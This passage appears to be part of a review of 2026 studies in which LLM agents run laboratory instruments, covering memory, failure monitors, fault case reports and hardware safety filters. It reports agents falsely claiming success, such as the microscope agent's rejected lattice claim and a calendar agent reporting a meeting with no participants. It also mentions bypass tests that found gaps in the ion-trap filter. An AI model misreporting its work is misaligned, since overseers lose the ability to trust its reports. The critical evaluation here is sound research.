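The 0.8 grams that arrived after the stop command is more than the half gram allowed, so an agent that stops pouring when the balance reads 4.0 grams will end up with about 4.8 and fail. If it stops at 3.2, it should end up with 4.0. With this rule, the fourth run met all three criteria. The fifth run, in which the agent raised the margin to 1.2 grams, also met them.

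The balance sends readings continuously, so the agent could detect that the extra water came after the stop command. A single weighing at the end would have shown only that the dish was too heavy.

Each run was a new session, and the agent's only memory of earlier runs was a folder of programs, notes and instructions. To measure the effect of these files, Xu and colleagues repeated one version of each task with the folder empty. The table compares runs of the same version. The times include the agent's reasoning, its programming and the arm's movements, but not waiting.

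| Task | With stored experience | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pour 30 g of water | 10 min, 2 of 2 criteria | 23 min, 2 of 2 |
| Heat a beaker and reweigh it | 20 min, 4 of 4 | 25 min, 4 of 4 |
| Pour 3 g into each of two dishes | Second run: 48 min, 2 of 3; fifth run: 22 min, 3 of 3 | 79 min, 1 of 3 |
| Calibrate two dishes for electrical measurements | 15 min, 2 of 2 | Stopped after 34 min, 1 of 2 |

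On the two easier tasks, stored experience saved time but did not affect success. In the calibration run without stored experience, the agent cracked one of the two dishes, a mould fitted with electrodes, before it had measured either, and the operator stopped the run. Agents with stored experience already had dish-handling programs from an earlier task, while this one had to write its own. An instrument check would not have prevented the damage, because a camera can only show a crack after it has formed.

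These controls test the value of memory but not of the instruments, because the agents without stored experience also logged claims and read the same balance. One of those agents still met only one of three criteria in the two-dish task. A direct test of the instruments would need runs in which the agent had no instrument checks during the work, and Xu and colleagues didn't do any. They also don't report how often a reading contradicted a claim.

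The sample is also small because each condition ran only once, on one bench with one operator. The controls came after the other runs. In the two-dish task, the gap between one criterion and two is a single result. People reviewed the stored notes between runs and corrected some of the text but none of the programs, so the agent didn't do all of the learning by itself.

The agent did ask the operator for less help with practice. It made three requests in each of the first two runs of the two-dish task, mostly for cleaning or refilling, and none in the fifth. In the run without stored experience, it made six requests, four of them asking the operator to look at the bench or at a measurement.

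Camera checks are also less independent than balance readings, because the agent has to interpret the pictures. While the gels heated for two hours, the agent monitored the hot plate with a program it had written to recognise the digits on the display. It labelled the program's reference images itself, used the program to classify 7,388 frames and looked again at the 216 that the program flagged. If the agent had mislabelled a digit, the program could have repeated that mistake in thousands of frames. The display also shows the temperature of the plate, not of the gel on top, which may be cooler.

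### A trained monitor that watches the robot

A monitor is useful for faults that do not appear in numerical readings, such as a flask slipping in the gripper. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LabRobFail*, trained one on more than 20,000 simulated recordings of robots doing chemistry. The simulator deliberately introduces faults by shifting the arm's target, making the gripper fail, changing an object's friction or weight, skipping a step, or substituting the wrong object.

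The monitor is a version of the open model Qwen3-VL with additional training. It receives still images from several cameras in chronological order. It reports whether an error occurred, in which frame, how serious the error is and what the robot should do about it. Fixed code turns the suggested correction into arm movements.

In scenes like those it was trained on, the monitor was right 90.8% of the time about whether a fault had occurred, and it identified the correct frame 77.2% of the time. Qwen3-VL without the training scored 59.5% and 5.6% on the same measures. GPT-5.4, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 52.3% on detection, little better than chance, and 15.9% on identifying the frame.

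With unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar scenes, the trained monitor's scores dropped to 71.0% for detecting a fault and 41.4% for finding the frame. The untrained model scored 62.8% for detection under the same conditions, so the advantage from training shrank from 31 percentage points to 8. A laboratory that bought different glassware and moved to another bench could lose most of the benefit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training only on simulated images leaves a gap between the training data and real laboratories.

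False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose one step in 50 fails, and a monitor correctly classifies 91% of failed steps and 91% of successful ones. Out of 1,000 steps, it would catch about 18 of the 20 failures and raise about 88 false alarms. About five out of six alarms would be false, and each false alarm could trigger an unnecessary correction.

Wang and colleagues then let the monitor correct two existing robot controllers, OpenVLA and ACT, on tasks such as picking up, placing and pouring. They tested eight combinations of controller and task, with 25 trials each. Success rose by 4 to 16 percentage points, which is only one to four extra successes per combination, so any single improvement could be due to chance. But all eight combinations improved, and total successes rose from 82 to 100 out of 200 trials, which suggests that the monitor helped.

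Even so, the robots still failed half the time. The best success rate for pouring was 48%, and one controller closed the door of a drying oven in only 20% of trials with the monitor's help. A correction helps little if the robot can't carry it out. Both controllers date from 2023 or 2024. A better one might benefit more from the monitor, or might make fewer errors for it to correct.

### Choosing the next step from what happened

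A robot also has to take account of what it is told. *Labference* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark in which the right next action depends on how the last one turned out. For example, two tubes of equal mass must sit opposite each other in a centrifuge with 12 slots. If the robot aims the first tube at slot 1 but the tube lands in slot 2, the second tube must go in slot 8 instead of slot 7. A robot that follows its original plan will unbalance the centrifuge, even if it inserts the second tube perfectly.

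The first results come from a weighing task. A sample of unknown mass is already on the balance, and the robot has to reach a target reading by adding a single weight of 10, 20, 50 or 100 grams. If the target is 180 grams and the balance reads 170, the robot should add the 10-gram weight.

For the benchmark, two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements, were trained on 180 demonstrations of the task. π0.5 chose the right weight in 20% of 50 trials and GR00T-N1.5 in 18%, while choosing at random would give 25%. In the example above, π0.5 moved the 100-gram weight onto the balance without dropping it. The models had learned to move weights but apparently not to use the reading.

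A system controlled by a GPT model did much better. It chose the right weight in all ten trials and completed eight, failing the other two because weights slipped or fell. It needed about 30 minutes of computing per trial for about 50 seconds of movement, and the simulator paused while the model computed, whereas a real reaction would have continued. The systems also faced different sets of trials, so the comparison is only rough.

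*Labference* also describes a planned test that would restart a robot from the same point with one kind of help at a time, such as the correct reading or the correct choice of weight. This would be a good way to find out which part of the correction fails.

### Declining to give a value

Sometimes the right response to a failed measurement is to report no result. Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026), in *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, tested whether an LLM agent would do this, using stored measurements of 203 thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. An automated laboratory had grown the films and used the measurements to choose the conditions for later films, so an invented value could have led it to choose poor conditions.

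The quantity of interest was the Urbach energy, which describes how gradually a material stops absorbing light below a certain photon energy. A small value usually indicates a more orderly crystal. In this range, the absorption *α* should follow

ln *α* = *E* / *E*ᵤ + *C*

where *E* is the energy of the light, *E*ᵤ is the Urbach energy and *C* is a constant. A plot of ln *α* against *E* should therefore contain a straight stretch, and its slope gives the Urbach energy. The laboratory's original script searches for this stretch and accepts it if the fit is good enough, with an R² of at least 0.995, where 1 is a perfect straight line. It returned a value for 183 films and failed on 20.

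The agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed each film in a fresh session. If the script had failed, the agent could make up to three small adjustments, such as lowering the R² threshold as far as 0.989 or moving the fitted stretch slightly. It couldn't change the data or the formula, and the script still calculated every value. The agent recovered a value for 16 of the 20 films and returned none for the other four.

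Wakabayashi and Ogawa show one of these four cases in detail. The film's spectrum has several broad shoulders instead of one clear edge, and the plot curves where it should be straight. The agent tried a looser threshold and different positions, then recorded that there was no reliable value to report. This decision looks right, and it probably helped that the agent's instructions explicitly allowed it.

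The 16 recoveries are less impressive because nine of them only required a lower threshold, which a few extra lines in the script could have handled. The agent's contribution was to judge whether the looser fit still made physical sense, but the study doesn't compare the recovered values with an expert's analysis or another measurement.

The agent also accepted all 183 values that the script had returned, which may all have been correct. Wakabayashi and Ogawa acknowledge that, because the script had already flagged the 20 failures, the test could not show whether the agent would notice a wrong value from a fit that appeared to succeed. Such an error is more dangerous than a flagged failure because nothing prompts anyone to check it.

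### What each check can catch

An agent may mistake a 1% solution for the pure chemical, as GPT-4o did with the electrolytes. If the same model rereads the plan, it will probably make the same mistake and find the arithmetic correct. A different model may catch the error if it understands the recipe better. Weighing what the robot dispenses won't reveal it, because the weight will match the small amount in the plan. Monitoring the transfer won't reveal it either, because the robot carries out the plan correctly.

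Rereading can't reveal water that arrives after the stop command, but a balance detects it within seconds. A camera might miss it, since 0.8 grams of water is less than a millilitre.

Shared assumptions also limit how much an extra checker can add. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of its procedures and a checker catches 80% of errors, whatever their cause. Undetected errors would remain in 2% of procedures, and a second, independent checker that is equally good would reduce this to 0.4%. But if half of the errors come from an assumption that the checkers share with the agent, the checkers miss all of that half. One checker then leaves errors in 6% of procedures, and two leave errors in 5.2%. In that case, a laboratory would gain more from a different kind of check, such as a test sample of known composition.

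A measurement at the end of an experiment can catch errors from any source, but it may not show which step caused them. One example is the 58% difference in conductivity between LabApprentice's two gels. The agent calculated each conductivity by dividing a calibration constant for the dish by the measured resistance. The resistances, 142 and 116 ohms, account for a difference of only 23%. The rest comes from the calibration constants, which Xu and colleagues had measured before the run and which differ by about 28%.

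The records of each step rule out a few causes. Both gels came from the same mixture and were on the same hot plate, and the balance recorded 5.3 and 5.6 grams in the dishes, both within the limits. But a real difference between the gels, poor contact with an electrode or a faulty calibration could each produce the same final number. Making several gels in each dish would help distinguish these causes, because a calibration fault would affect every gel in the same dish.

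## Case reports of faults the agents did not resolve alone

Controlled tests include only faults that someone thought of beforehand. A case report follows one experiment closely, including any accidental faults, so it can show why an agent got stuck but not how often agents do. Two reports from 2026 are especially detailed, one about the tunnelling microscope at Boston College and the other about trapped ions at Duke University. Both agents ran on strong models and did a lot of work correctly before they needed human help.

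### The tip as a hidden state

In a tunnelling microscope, the current falls so steeply with distance that almost all of it passes through the tip atom closest to the surface. The image is sharp if a single atom sticks out, but if two clusters stick out equally far, the current passes through both and each feature of the surface appears twice. The agent can judge the state of the tip only from the images, and Cheng and colleagues point out that it can't distinguish two physical states that produce the same readbacks.

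Pulsing the tip or pressing it into the sample is a crude repair, and a pulse can ruin a good tip. *Autonomous Scanning Probe Microscopy in-situ Tip Conditioning through Machine Learning* (2018), which automated the repair with an image classifier, reports that operators typically have to repeat it many times before the tip recovers.

Suppose each pulse leaves the tip sharp 20% of the time, whatever its state before. An operator would need five pulses on average to get a sharp tip, and an unnecessary pulse would ruin a sharp tip 80% of the time. An agent that misreads the images can therefore stop with a bad tip or ruin a good one.

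### Training and two runs without help

Cheng and colleagues trained the agent in what they call a brief apprenticeship, and their records of its work span only 13 days in July 2026. The model itself did not change. The agent had standing instructions to reflect on each action and its outcome, and to update its notes during the run. The resulting skills covered exploring a sample, conditioning and pulsing a tip, and inferring hidden states.

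The agent's two runs without human messages lasted 70.8 and 116 minutes, and both results passed the expert's check. The sample was a crystal of iron telluride, whose lattice should appear as four bright spots in the Fourier transform of a good image. The team calculated how clearly the spots stood out:

*Z* = ¼ Σ (*Sᵢ* − *B*) / *D*

Here *Sᵢ* is the strength of the image's Fourier transform at spot *i*, *B* is the median strength of the background around it, and *D* is the typical deviation of the background from that median. The score does not rely on the agent's judgement, but the team set no pass mark and used the score alongside the images, so the verdict still depended partly on the expert's visual judgement.

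Two successes in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 78%. In one run the agent also produced a spin-polarised tip without being asked. The current through such a tip depends on the magnetism of the surface as well as its shape. Cheng and colleagues suggest that an agent could prepare these tips systematically, but one unplanned result is weak evidence for this because the effect of each pulse is so unpredictable.

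### A bent tip, a dirty surface and a jammed motor

In the run with the secretly bent tip, the agent noticed a problem because the images kept showing abnormalities and the current spiked. It suspected that the tip had a second apex. It also made the claim about the atomic lattice that the operator rejected. It stopped when it had run out of ways to condition the tip.

Stopping was sensible, because pulses rearrange the atoms at the end of a tip and are unlikely to straighten a bent wire. A person then took over and could not resolve the lattice either, so the agent's failure to rescue the tip is not evidence that it was less skilled than a human operator. Its false report of success is more worrying, because nobody would have rejected it at the time in an unattended run.

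In another run, the agent could not find a suitable area of the surface and proposed replacing the tip. The operator turned the sample holder by 120 degrees by hand, which exposed a fresh region. The agent had no tool for this and did not know it was possible. It then reported success after 29 minutes, with no voltage pulses and only one mild shake. Cheng and colleagues infer that the tip may already have been close to the required condition. If so, the agent was wrong to blame the tip, and replacing it would have meant discarding one that was nearly finished.

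The third fault was the jam in the walker, the piezoelectric motor that moves the tip. The operator did not mention it at first. The agent noticed that the surface looked abnormal wherever the tip landed, guessed that the tip had walked off the crystal onto the mounting epoxy, and commanded longer moves. Later it realised that it knew how many steps it had commanded but not how far the walker had gone, so it could not be sure where the tip was. This was correct and useful, but the agent still did not identify the jam.

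The operator then told the agent about the jam and raised the motor's drive voltage from 170 to 180 volts, a common fix. The software could have made this change, but the team had disabled that control for safety. The agent then sent three more commands of 2,000 steps each. These 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres, a distance the team later worked out from the positions of impurities in the images.

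The agent eventually reported success, and the final image passed the expert's check. Cheng and colleagues describe this as recovery after the disclosure and the voltage change. But the tip hardly moved during those 6,000 steps, so it is unclear how much either contributed to the recovery.

In two other runs, the operator told the agent about the jam at the start. One agent changed how it moved around the sample and succeeded without further help. But the weaker model in the study never delivered a usable tip, and in a failed run the agent kept commanding longer moves, up to 3,000 steps, even though the operator had disclosed the jam at launch.

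| Fault | Did the agent notice a problem? | Did it name the cause? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bent tip, not disclosed | Yes | No, it suspected a second apex | The agent stopped, and a person could not fix it either |
| No clean surface | Yes | No, it proposed a new tip | Success after a person turned the sample |
| Jammed motor, not disclosed | Yes | No, it suspected epoxy | Success after the operator disclosed the jam and raised the voltage |
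| Jammed motor, disclosed | The operator told it | The operator told it | Success in one run, failure in another |

The agents noticed every undisclosed fault but did not identify any of the causes. For the bent tip and the jam, they gave explanations they had learned during their apprenticeship, such as a second apex, a contaminated surface or epoxy. These are reasonable first guesses, as they are presumably common causes of bad images. At Genentech, Claude similarly mistook the effects of bubbles for software failures.

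Agents can also fail to notice that a command has not had its intended effect when they have the data that shows it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of Claude agents that chose where to measure a sample at a beamline in Brookhaven, New York. The minimum distance between measurements was set to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent confirmed the setting, but the measured positions stayed on a grid of 0.05 millimetres. The agents had these positions but had checked only the setting. The scientist noticed the problem in a plot, and another agent then corrected the code.

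Luthra and colleagues used language models to trace every correction in the logs of three such experiments. The same participant, human or agent, introduced, caught and fixed the error in only 7% to 13% of corrections. Between 59% and 68% involved at least two participants. The data come from one scientist at one beamline, but they suggest that isolated self-correction was a small part of how that team dealt with errors.

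### Five calibration stages at Duke

In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 control of an experiment that traps a calcium ion next to a molecular ion. The agent wrote its own control programs, and a safety filter checked them before they reached the hardware. The agent built a five-stage calibration procedure, and each stage began with a short request.

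| Stage | Purpose | Operator's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doppler cooling | Slow the ions with a laser | None |
| Spectroscopy | Find the frequency of the transition used as a qubit | None |
| Sideband cooling | Remove most of the remaining motion | Improve the measurements and shorten the sequence |
| Rabi flopping | Find the pulse length that switches the qubit | None |
| Ramsey interferometry | Measure how long the qubit stays coherent | None |

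The requests were short, but the operator also supplied a lot of information, including the laser alignment, the magnetic field strength and the frequencies at which the ions vibrate in the trap.

In the third stage, random noise made the measurements of the ions' motion unstable. The agent had been reading each peak at a single point. The operator advised it to scan across the peaks and fit a curve, take more shots per point, and accept a result only if the fit was good enough. More shots help because each one shows only whether the ion is bright or dark, so the probability has to be estimated from many shots. If the ion has a 20% chance of being bright, the standard error of that estimate falls from 8 percentage points with 25 shots to 4 with 100.

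The operator also wanted a faster sequence, and the agent shortened it from about 80 milliseconds to 19, with similar cooling. At the end, the two modes of motion averaged 0.20 and 0.45 quanta of energy, close to the lowest possible state. This is a strong result for an agent that started without ready-made routines. Wang and colleagues plan to compare it systematically with the laboratory's handwritten procedure but have not yet done so.

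### Cancelling magnetic noise

The next task was harder. Power lines produce a magnetic field that oscillates at 60 hertz, and this field shifts the qubit's frequency and limits how long it stays coherent. The agent had to cancel the field with a coil, using a separate device to generate the waveform. The field contains several harmonics, which are multiples of the basic frequency:

*b*(*t*) = Σ *bₖ* cos(2π · 60*k* · *t* + *φₖ*)

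where *bₖ* is the strength of harmonic *k* and *φₖ* is its phase.

The first approach adjusted only the strength and time delay of the whole waveform. This improved the coherence time substantially, but then the gains stopped. The coil and its amplifier shift the phase of each harmonic by a different amount, so a single delay cannot cancel every harmonic. If a cancelling harmonic has the right strength but its phase is wrong by an angle *ε*, a fraction 2 sin(*ε*/2) of that harmonic remains, which is about half for an error of 30 degrees.

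The solution was to measure how the coil changes each harmonic and correct each one separately. The agent did not find this solution by itself. It kept adjusting the two numbers and repeatedly declared that the optimisation had converged. It may have found the best values of those two numbers, but a different method could still have improved the cancellation.

The operator also intervened when the agent fitted a smooth decay to coherence data that collapsed after about 180 microseconds and then partly recovered. The recovery is a sign of a regular oscillation, because random noise would not restore the lost signal. The operator also advised the agent to measure success by coherence time, corrected its description of the phase, and identified faulty fits that would have made the coherence time look longer than it was.

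With this help, the compensation extended the coherence time to 1,483 ± 73 microseconds. For comparison, the team also started each measurement at the same point in the power-line cycle, so that the field affected every measurement equally. This gave 1,497 microseconds without compensation and 1,436 with it, which is the same within the uncertainties. The agreement is good evidence that the waveform cancelled the field. The agent did the scanning, programming and fitting, but a person had to redirect it whenever a method reached its limit.

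### Why the agent stayed with a failing method

After the campaign, Wang and colleagues took four of the questions on which the operator had stepped in and put each one clearly to the same model in a fresh context. The questions covered the shape of the decay, the correction for each harmonic, how to measure the coil's response, and what the synchronised measurements implied about the best achievable result. The model answered all four correctly, so missing knowledge does not explain why the agent needed help with them.

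Wang and colleagues think accumulated context kept the agent on the same approach. Once the task has been framed as tuning two numbers, each further attempt adds more text about tuning them. The model conditions its next output on this text, so it tends to continue in the same way. To change course, it would have to contradict all the earlier text, which it does not do unprompted. The team cautions that this explanation comes from a single campaign and specific versions of the model.

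The isolated questions also don't test the accumulated-context explanation very well, because they changed two things at once. The model had a fresh context, and it received a question that somebody had already worked out. For someone who is stuck, finding that question is often the hardest part. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes cannot test the ability to reframe a problem. A more informative experiment would ask the same clear questions in the middle of the long session, and would also give a fresh model the full record with an open question, such as what to try next. If the model answered the clear questions mid-session but the fresh model failed on the open one, accumulated context would be a poor explanation.

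The agent worked across many sessions and reloaded its goal, working memory and record of progress from files each time, so starting a new session did not reliably free it from its old framing. Either the files preserved that framing, or the length of the conversation was not the main problem.

Research on other tasks only partly supports the explanation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier errors. Showing a 12-billion-parameter model only its most recent turns improved its performance considerably. But *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect of earlier errors disappears when models reason before answering, and the Duke agent used extended reasoning. The tasks were also long series of simple steps, whereas the Duke agent carried out its steps well but chose the wrong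 overall method.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel, testing what happens when a software tool changes without notice. In one example, a calendar tool's "attendees" field was renamed "guests". An agent that had used the old version kept writing "attendees", although it had been given the new tool description. The calendar stored the meeting without any participants, and the agent reported success.

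Across six models, when the documentation was incomplete, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, compared with 100% for agents with valid experience and 23% for agents with outdated experience. Outdated experience also caused problems when it was stored in memory files or skills instead of the conversation. It is therefore plausible that the Duke agent's files led it to keep trying the same approach, in which case clearing the conversation would not be enough to stop it.

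In the same experiments, most of the harm disappeared when the earlier history included a step that checked the result, because the agents copied the check along with the other steps. A laboratory training an agent on a microscope could therefore measure how far the tip has moved after every walk. Nobody has shown that this works on an instrument, but it would take little effort to try.

Wang and colleagues also propose software that could detect a poor fit and prompt the agent to question its model, or restart the agent at intervals with the goal restated. They are building a supervising agent that holds the goal and a record of what the other agents have tried, but does no experimental work. The supervisor would have to be good at recognising a stalled approach from the record, which the isolated questions did not measure.

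### The diamond sensor and its calibration offset

*Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which GPT-5.5 studied nitrogen-vacancy centres, which are defects in diamond whose electron spins respond to magnetic fields. The agent had to find a suitable defect, measure how long its spin stayed coherent, and look for signs of a nearby carbon-13 nucleus. It completed two such projects without further human input, in 6.3 and 18.9 hours. In a third, which took 22.2 hours, it missed an error in its own calibration.

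The measurement uses two microwave pulses separated by a waiting time. The agent deliberately sets the microwaves slightly off the spin's resonance, and the signal then oscillates at the difference between the two frequencies. If the calibrated resonance is itself wrong, the oscillation frequency becomes

*f* = |*δ* + *ε*|

where *δ* is the intended difference and *ε* is the calibration error. With *δ* = 1.5 megahertz and *ε* = 0.6, the signal would oscillate at 2.1 megahertz instead of 1.5. An agent that assumed a perfect calibration would have to find some other cause for the shift.

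The error arose because the agent applied a sensible warning too broadly. Its memory file included an instruction not to treat a successful curve fit as proof that a resonance existed. The agent took this as a reason not to use fits to find the frequency either, and chose the lowest measured point instead. Even without noise, that point can be wrong by up to half the spacing between measurements. Late in the project, a new measurement led the agent to move its microwave frequency by 0.6 megahertz, which was large compared with the intended differences of 1.0 and 1.5 megahertz. The agent still did not consider that some error might remain.

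A person then advised the agent to consider that a calibration offset might remain. The agent reanalysed the existing data and found that a shifted pattern of three frequencies fitted better than any single frequency. This made a nearby carbon-13 nucleus plausible, but only if the offset was real. The existing data were sufficient for this analysis once the person had suggested the offset.

Isogawa and colleagues turned this project into a test by saving its files after each of five measurements and asking new agents to analyse the latest data and recommend what to do next. The request did not mention calibration. An answer passed only if it suggested that an error in the calibrated frequency might be affecting the signal. The table gives the number of passes out of 100 runs.

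| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Medium | 13 | 17 | 42 |
| High | 17 | 21 | 55 |
| Extra high | 20 | 34 | 49 |

The newer models did much better, and models released since may do better still. But even the best combination missed the idea in almost half of its runs, and no model found it after the fourth measurement. The scoring was strict. An answer failed if it requested more measurements without naming the calibration, even though those measurements might have exposed the error.

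This also bears on the Duke explanation, because each run was a new call to the model with no long conversation behind it, and most runs still missed the offset. An agent can therefore fail to reframe a problem even without a long conversation, although the project notes could again have passed on the earlier interpretation.

However, more reasoning can also lead a model to report signals that aren't there. In a second test, the models had to judge whether a measurement contained a resonance, which would appear as a dip in the diamond's fluorescence. Given only the data and the pulse sequence, GPT-5.5 reported a resonance in 14.8% of the measurements that had none at low effort and 53.2% at extra high effort, apparently because more reasoning gave it more ways to explain random fluctuations.

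Requiring the models to first calculate the expected size of the dip kept false positives below 4% in every case. Giving GPT-5.5 all 96 measurements at once also brought its accuracy to between 96% and 100%, probably because it could compare them. The tendency that helps an agent think of a hidden offset can also lead it to see effects that aren't there, so new ideas need a numerical check.

### Missing information, missing controls or poor reasoning

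The easiest explanation to recognise is that the agent lacked a control it needed to fix the fault. *PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Claude Opus 5 ran a mass spectrometer that wears away the surface of a sample with an ion beam, so it can't measure the same spot twice. When the ion source cut out, the agent discarded the measurement and repeated it at a spare location. The signal there was about 30% too low. The agent concluded that the fault was not temporary, paused the run and called the operator, who realigned the source.

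The agent had enough information and reasoned well, but it had no way to make the repair. The plan also helped, because it listed calling the operator as one of four permitted decisions and allowed only one repeat without changes. A fixed program following those rules might have stopped at the same point.

The agents at Boston College also had no controls for turning the sample or raising the motor's voltage. This explains why they could not recover alone, but an agent without a control can still ask for the right repair, as the one at Oak Ridge effectively did. The agent with the dirty surface asked for a new tip instead, perhaps because nobody had told it that the sample could be turned.

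The agent most likely failed to diagnose the bent tip because it lacked information. A bend may look much like a second apex in the images alone. A camera aimed at the tip might have shown which it was, but more reasoning probably would not have. Cheng and colleagues similarly argue that instruments may need additional sensors for what human operators currently learn by looking. However, a lack of information does not excuse the agent's claim to have resolved the lattice, since the operator rejected that claim using the same image.

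The jammed motor is a less clear case. The instrument did not report the tip's position, but the images contained indirect evidence of it, which the team later used to work out the 6.5 nanometres. An agent could have found that the tip was barely moving by comparing the impurities from one image to the next, and ordinary code could do the same calculation automatically.

Poor reasoning is the explanation that best fits the Duke and diamond cases, because both agents had the data and controls they needed. Ríos-García and colleagues found similar problems in scientific agents more broadly, which ignored evidence in 68% of the runs examined and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. Those agents used older models, however, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that modern reasoning models can make exact probability updates when given the evidence directly, and remain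 consistent over more than ten data points.

These findings are compatible if the difficulty lies in thinking of the right explanation. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an explanation *H* after evidence *E*:

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) *P*(*H*) / Σ *P*(*E* | *Hⱼ*) *P*(*Hⱼ*)

The sum covers only the explanations the agent considers. Suppose the microscope agent considers two equally likely ones, that the tip is over epoxy or over a dirty part of the crystal, and that a bad image is three times as likely over epoxy. After four bad landings, the odds are 81 to 1 in favour of epoxy. These odds assume that the tip landed in four separate places. If the motor has jammed, the tip landed in practically the same place each time, and four bad images provide little more evidence than one. An agent that never considers a jam will become more confident in the wrong answer with every landing.

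The restart test planned for *Labference* would also help distinguish these three explanations. For the tunnelling microscope, the single piece of help could be a position reading, control of the voltage, or the suggestion that the motor has jammed. The runs with a disclosed jam were close to this test, because the agents were told at the start that the motor had jammed. One agent changed its strategy in response, but knowing the cause was not enough to make the other do so.

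## Tests of the limits placed between agent and hardware

At Duke, Claude wrote its own control programs for the ion trap but could not run them directly. Every program went first to a safety filter, which Wang and colleagues designed assuming the agent would make honest mistakes. Other laboratories replace code with a fixed set of typed commands or approve a whole series of measurements in advance. All of these designs are much better at blocking bad commands than at preventing bad experiments.

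### The trapped-ion safety filter

Suppose the agent writes a script that scans a laser across a range of frequencies. The agent has no direct connection to the control system, so it submits the script as a tool call, which goes to the filter. The filter searches the code for constructs that could reach the host computer, such as instructions that start other programs, and rejects the script if it finds any.

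The script then runs in a simulator on a separate computer, where software models replace the real devices. The simulator lists every hardware operation the script would perform, including each frequency, voltage and pulse. The filter compares each operation with the limits the operator has set for that device. A single value outside its range blocks the call.

If every value is within range, the filter issues a token that permits only that exact call, so the agent can't get approval for a harmless script and then run a different one. Running the call uses up the token. If the agent resubmits an identical script, it gets a new token without another simulation.

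A person decides when the simulation is inconclusive or when a script uses a device for which the operator has set no limits. Some actions always need a person's permission, including switching off the radio-frequency field that confines the ions, because this loses all of them and the team has to reload the trap. Any command to the waveform generator that cancelled the magnetic noise also needs permission, because the simulator doesn't include that device. Permission can cover several repetitions of an action, and the operator can revoke it. The filter records every call and decision in a log whose entries can't be changed or deleted, so the team can later reconstruct what the agent did.

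The agent can't use some equipment at all. The filter rejects any script that operates the valve letting oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap has its own power supply, and the agent has no interface to it.

The simulator also restricts which scripts the agent can write. It contains no ions, so its model of the light detector always returns a count of zero. If a script does one thing when the ion is bright and another when it is dark, the simulator follows only the dark branch. A script with *n* such measurements can have 2*ⁿ* paths, or more than a million for 20 measurements. The filter therefore rejects scripts it recognises as branching on a measurement. The agent can still read the results of one script and write a different one, but it can't write code that reacts to an ion's state while a sequence is running.

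Wang and colleagues tested the filter on a second system, at the University of Maryland, with 631 realistic calibration scripts, and it approved all of them. The scripts covered cooling, spectroscopy and the qubit measurements that the agent had built at Duke. If the scripts were a random sample of legitimate work, this result would put the false rejection rate below 0.5%, at 95% confidence.

But the sample was a nonrandom set of standard calibrations, whose operations don't depend on measurements made along the way. Physicists have good reasons to write scripts whose operations do. The filter can also wrongly reject legitimate work. Wang and colleagues conclude that it never does, because every decision follows from fixed limits and the simulated operations, but if an operator sets a limit too low, the filter will reject the same good script every time.

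A clear advantage of the fixed rules is that no language model takes part in the decision, so the agent can't get an exception by arguing for one. Wang and colleagues also tested the filter with scripts designed to bypass it and found gaps they have not yet closed.

### Typed commands with fixed ranges

In the design that dos Reis and Dravid published in July 2026, the agent can call only 30 tools and can't send code to the microscope. Each tool has a schema that lists its arguments with their types, units and permitted ranges. An exposure, for example, must last between 0.001 and 60 seconds. The server rejects values outside these ranges, arguments that the schema doesn't list, and image regions that extend beyond the image. Its error message identifies the argument and the limit. When the server rejected a 95-degree tilt, the agent told the operator and proposed an angle within the range.

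All 120 tests that didn't involve a language model passed. Only 22 of them checked command validation, while the rest covered other parts of the software, such as the simulated microscope and the link to a vendor's program. In 15 further tests, a small open model, Qwen 2.5, had to choose the tools and fill in their arguments. It passed 12 to 15 of these, depending on the run, and failed the others because it put steps in the wrong order.

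The schema can't catch these failures because the server checks one call at a time, and every command in a wrongly ordered sequence can be valid. The Duke filter simulates the whole script, so it can also catch a value that exceeds its limit only after a loop has increased it many times. But a schema is much easier to write than a simulator, and the agent can branch on a measurement at any point because it chooses each call after seeing the last result.

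All of these tests ran in software, so they can't show how the design would perform on a real microscope. Dos Reis and Dravid call the result "bounded execution at the tool boundary, not safety". They say a laboratory also needs hardware interlocks, a person's approval for risky operations, facility rules, and models of how the electron beam damages a sample.

A laboratory can also combine typed commands with code. In Du and colleagues' X-ray agent, the tools that move motors check the positions, and an error prompts the agent to revise its call. Python and shell code can run in a container, which restricts the files and network connections the code can reach.

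### Approving a campaign instead of each measurement

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the University of Toronto that chooses measurements within an approved campaign. The instrument was a liquid chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. Chemists had prepared a plate with 28 wells: six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls. The aim was to find the well that produced the most of a particular dye.

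Before the campaign, a researcher approves its objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the wells the agent may use. The researcher must also turn on the agent's permission to act. The agent can then submit one well after another without asking for further approval.

Each submission from the agent is only a request to the laboratory's own software, so the agent still doesn't control the instrument. The software starts the run only if the campaign allows the well, the method is on an approved list, nobody else is using the instrument and the queue has room.

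During the physical campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason for refusal | Number |
|---|---|
| The same call had just been repeated | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

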